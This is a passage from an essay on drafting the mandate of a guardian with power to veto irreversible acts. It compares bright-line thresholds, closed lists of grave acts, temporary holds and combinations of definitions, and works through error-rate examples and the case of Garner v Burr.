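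The error rate would also have to be the same for everyone. Waghmare and Sufi found mismatched labels for software tools, which suggests that 95 per cent is optimistic, even allowing for the difficulty of their sample.

A simple rule applied first would help more. A checkable exemption could cover, for example, anything that one household can do to its own property. If it removed 900 of the 990 harmless proposals, a 95 per cent test would wrongly block 4.5 of the remaining 90, and total refusals would fall from 59 to 14, most of them right. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the remaining proposals would be harder to judge. Drafters would also have to keep dangerous acts out of the exemption, since someone can publish a weapon design from home.

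### Four ways to write the mandate

The first way is to use a single threshold with all five settings fixed. The guardian could block any act if the people living under it had less than a 50 per cent chance of restoring a listed feature within 100 years at a cost below 1 per cent of world output. Applicants would know whether their act could be blocked, and critics could check each refusal against the text.

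The strongest objection to a bright line is that applicants will shape their proposals to fall just inside it. If a company fits its probe with a recall system that works 51 per cent of the time, the probe passes. After ten such launches, the chance of being able to recall them all is 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. A ministry could also split a highway into sections, each cheap enough to remove.

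One reply is that the law should often encourage applicants to shape their proposals. A probe with a recall system is more reversible than one without, and if the required probability were 0.99, applicants would have a strong reason to build good recall systems. This works only if they change what they build and not just the estimate, so someone else has to do the measuring. To deal with splitting, the drafters could limit the total undo cost of all the acts allowed in a decade. But a shared limit would give everyone a reason to apply early, and the guardian might have to refuse a hospital because an earlier golf course had used up too much of the limit.

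Another way to limit the veto is to apply it only to a closed list of acts, such as launching anything that can copy itself beyond the solar system, or giving any system control of an army that people can't take back. A list protects ordinary life from the veto more securely than any definition does, and people who disagree about ethics can still agree on it. A totalist might list self-copying probes because the wrong settlers could waste the galaxy, while a critical-level theorist might list them because settlers could lead lives below the critical level.

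A list can't include acts nobody has thought of. Suppose a new kind of grave act becomes possible every 20 years, a legislature takes two years to add it to the list, and in each of those two years there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody does it. Over 200 years, the list would be incomplete for 20 years in total, so the chance that nobody commits an unlisted act is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If AI compressed a century of research into a few years, new kinds of act would arrive faster than most legislatures could respond.

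Even the listed words will cause disputes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes the English case of Garner v Burr (1951). A statute forbade using a vehicle without pneumatic tyres on a road, and Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and pulled it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because the law was meant to protect roads and the coop could damage them. A company could raise the same kind of question with a probe that doesn't copy itself but carries robots that can build a factory to make copies of it.

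The best reply to both problems is to pair the list with a weaker power. The guardian could put a two-year hold on an unlisted act while the legislature decided whether to add it. Legal scholars have studied many such mixtures of rules and standards. *Surveying the "Forms of Doctrine" on the Bright Line Balancing Test Continuum* places escape hatches, exceptions and multi-factor tests between pure rules and pure standards. Using a hold takes some judgement, but a mistaken hold would delay an act by only two years, whereas a mistaken veto could block it for centuries. In the example, holds that always worked would remove the risk from unlisted acts. Holds that caught only half of those acts would raise the chance of getting through 200 years from 36 to about 60 per cent.

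The mandate could instead allow a veto only where several definitions agree, much as supervaluationists ask what holds on every acceptable way of making a word precise. Requiring all four to agree would be useless, because none of the eight test cases is blocked under all four. Requiring three would allow a veto of the probes, the AI handover and the weapon design, but not of the highway. The error rates also look good if each definition comes with a 95 per cent test and the errors are independent. Requiring three would then produce one wrong refusal in about two batches and miss one grave act in about seven batches.

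The four definitions measure different things, but their errors aren't independent. Three of them allow the altered motives because a way back exists, whether or not anyone will take it. Because they share this blind spot, their agreement shouldn't count as three separate findings of safety. A defender could reply that a guardian with so much power should act only when the case is overwhelming, and that the altered motives could go on a list. That is a fair reply, but the guardian would then be relying on the list in the case where the definitions fail.

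The widest mandate would allow a veto wherever any one definition applies. It could cover all eight cases, and four independent tests that were each 95 per cent accurate would almost never all miss a grave act. But they would also block about 184 harmless proposals in every 1,000. The more serious objection is that the guardian could choose whichever definition suited it, using the social one to veto votes for women and the physical one to veto a bedroom lamp. Requiring the loss to be serious would prevent the veto of the lamp but not of votes for women, since a lasting change in who governs is serious by any factual measure.

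The trigger "any one definition applies" would be much safer if it led to something less than a veto. As Sunstein describes, the American National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a proposal, and courts have insisted that they do so before making those commitments. A vague phrase does limited damage when it leads only to a discussion. The trigger could similarly lead to a public review and a two-year hold, with a veto reserved for the list. The mandate would have to allow only one hold for each act, or the guardian could impose a permanent ban by renewing the hold.
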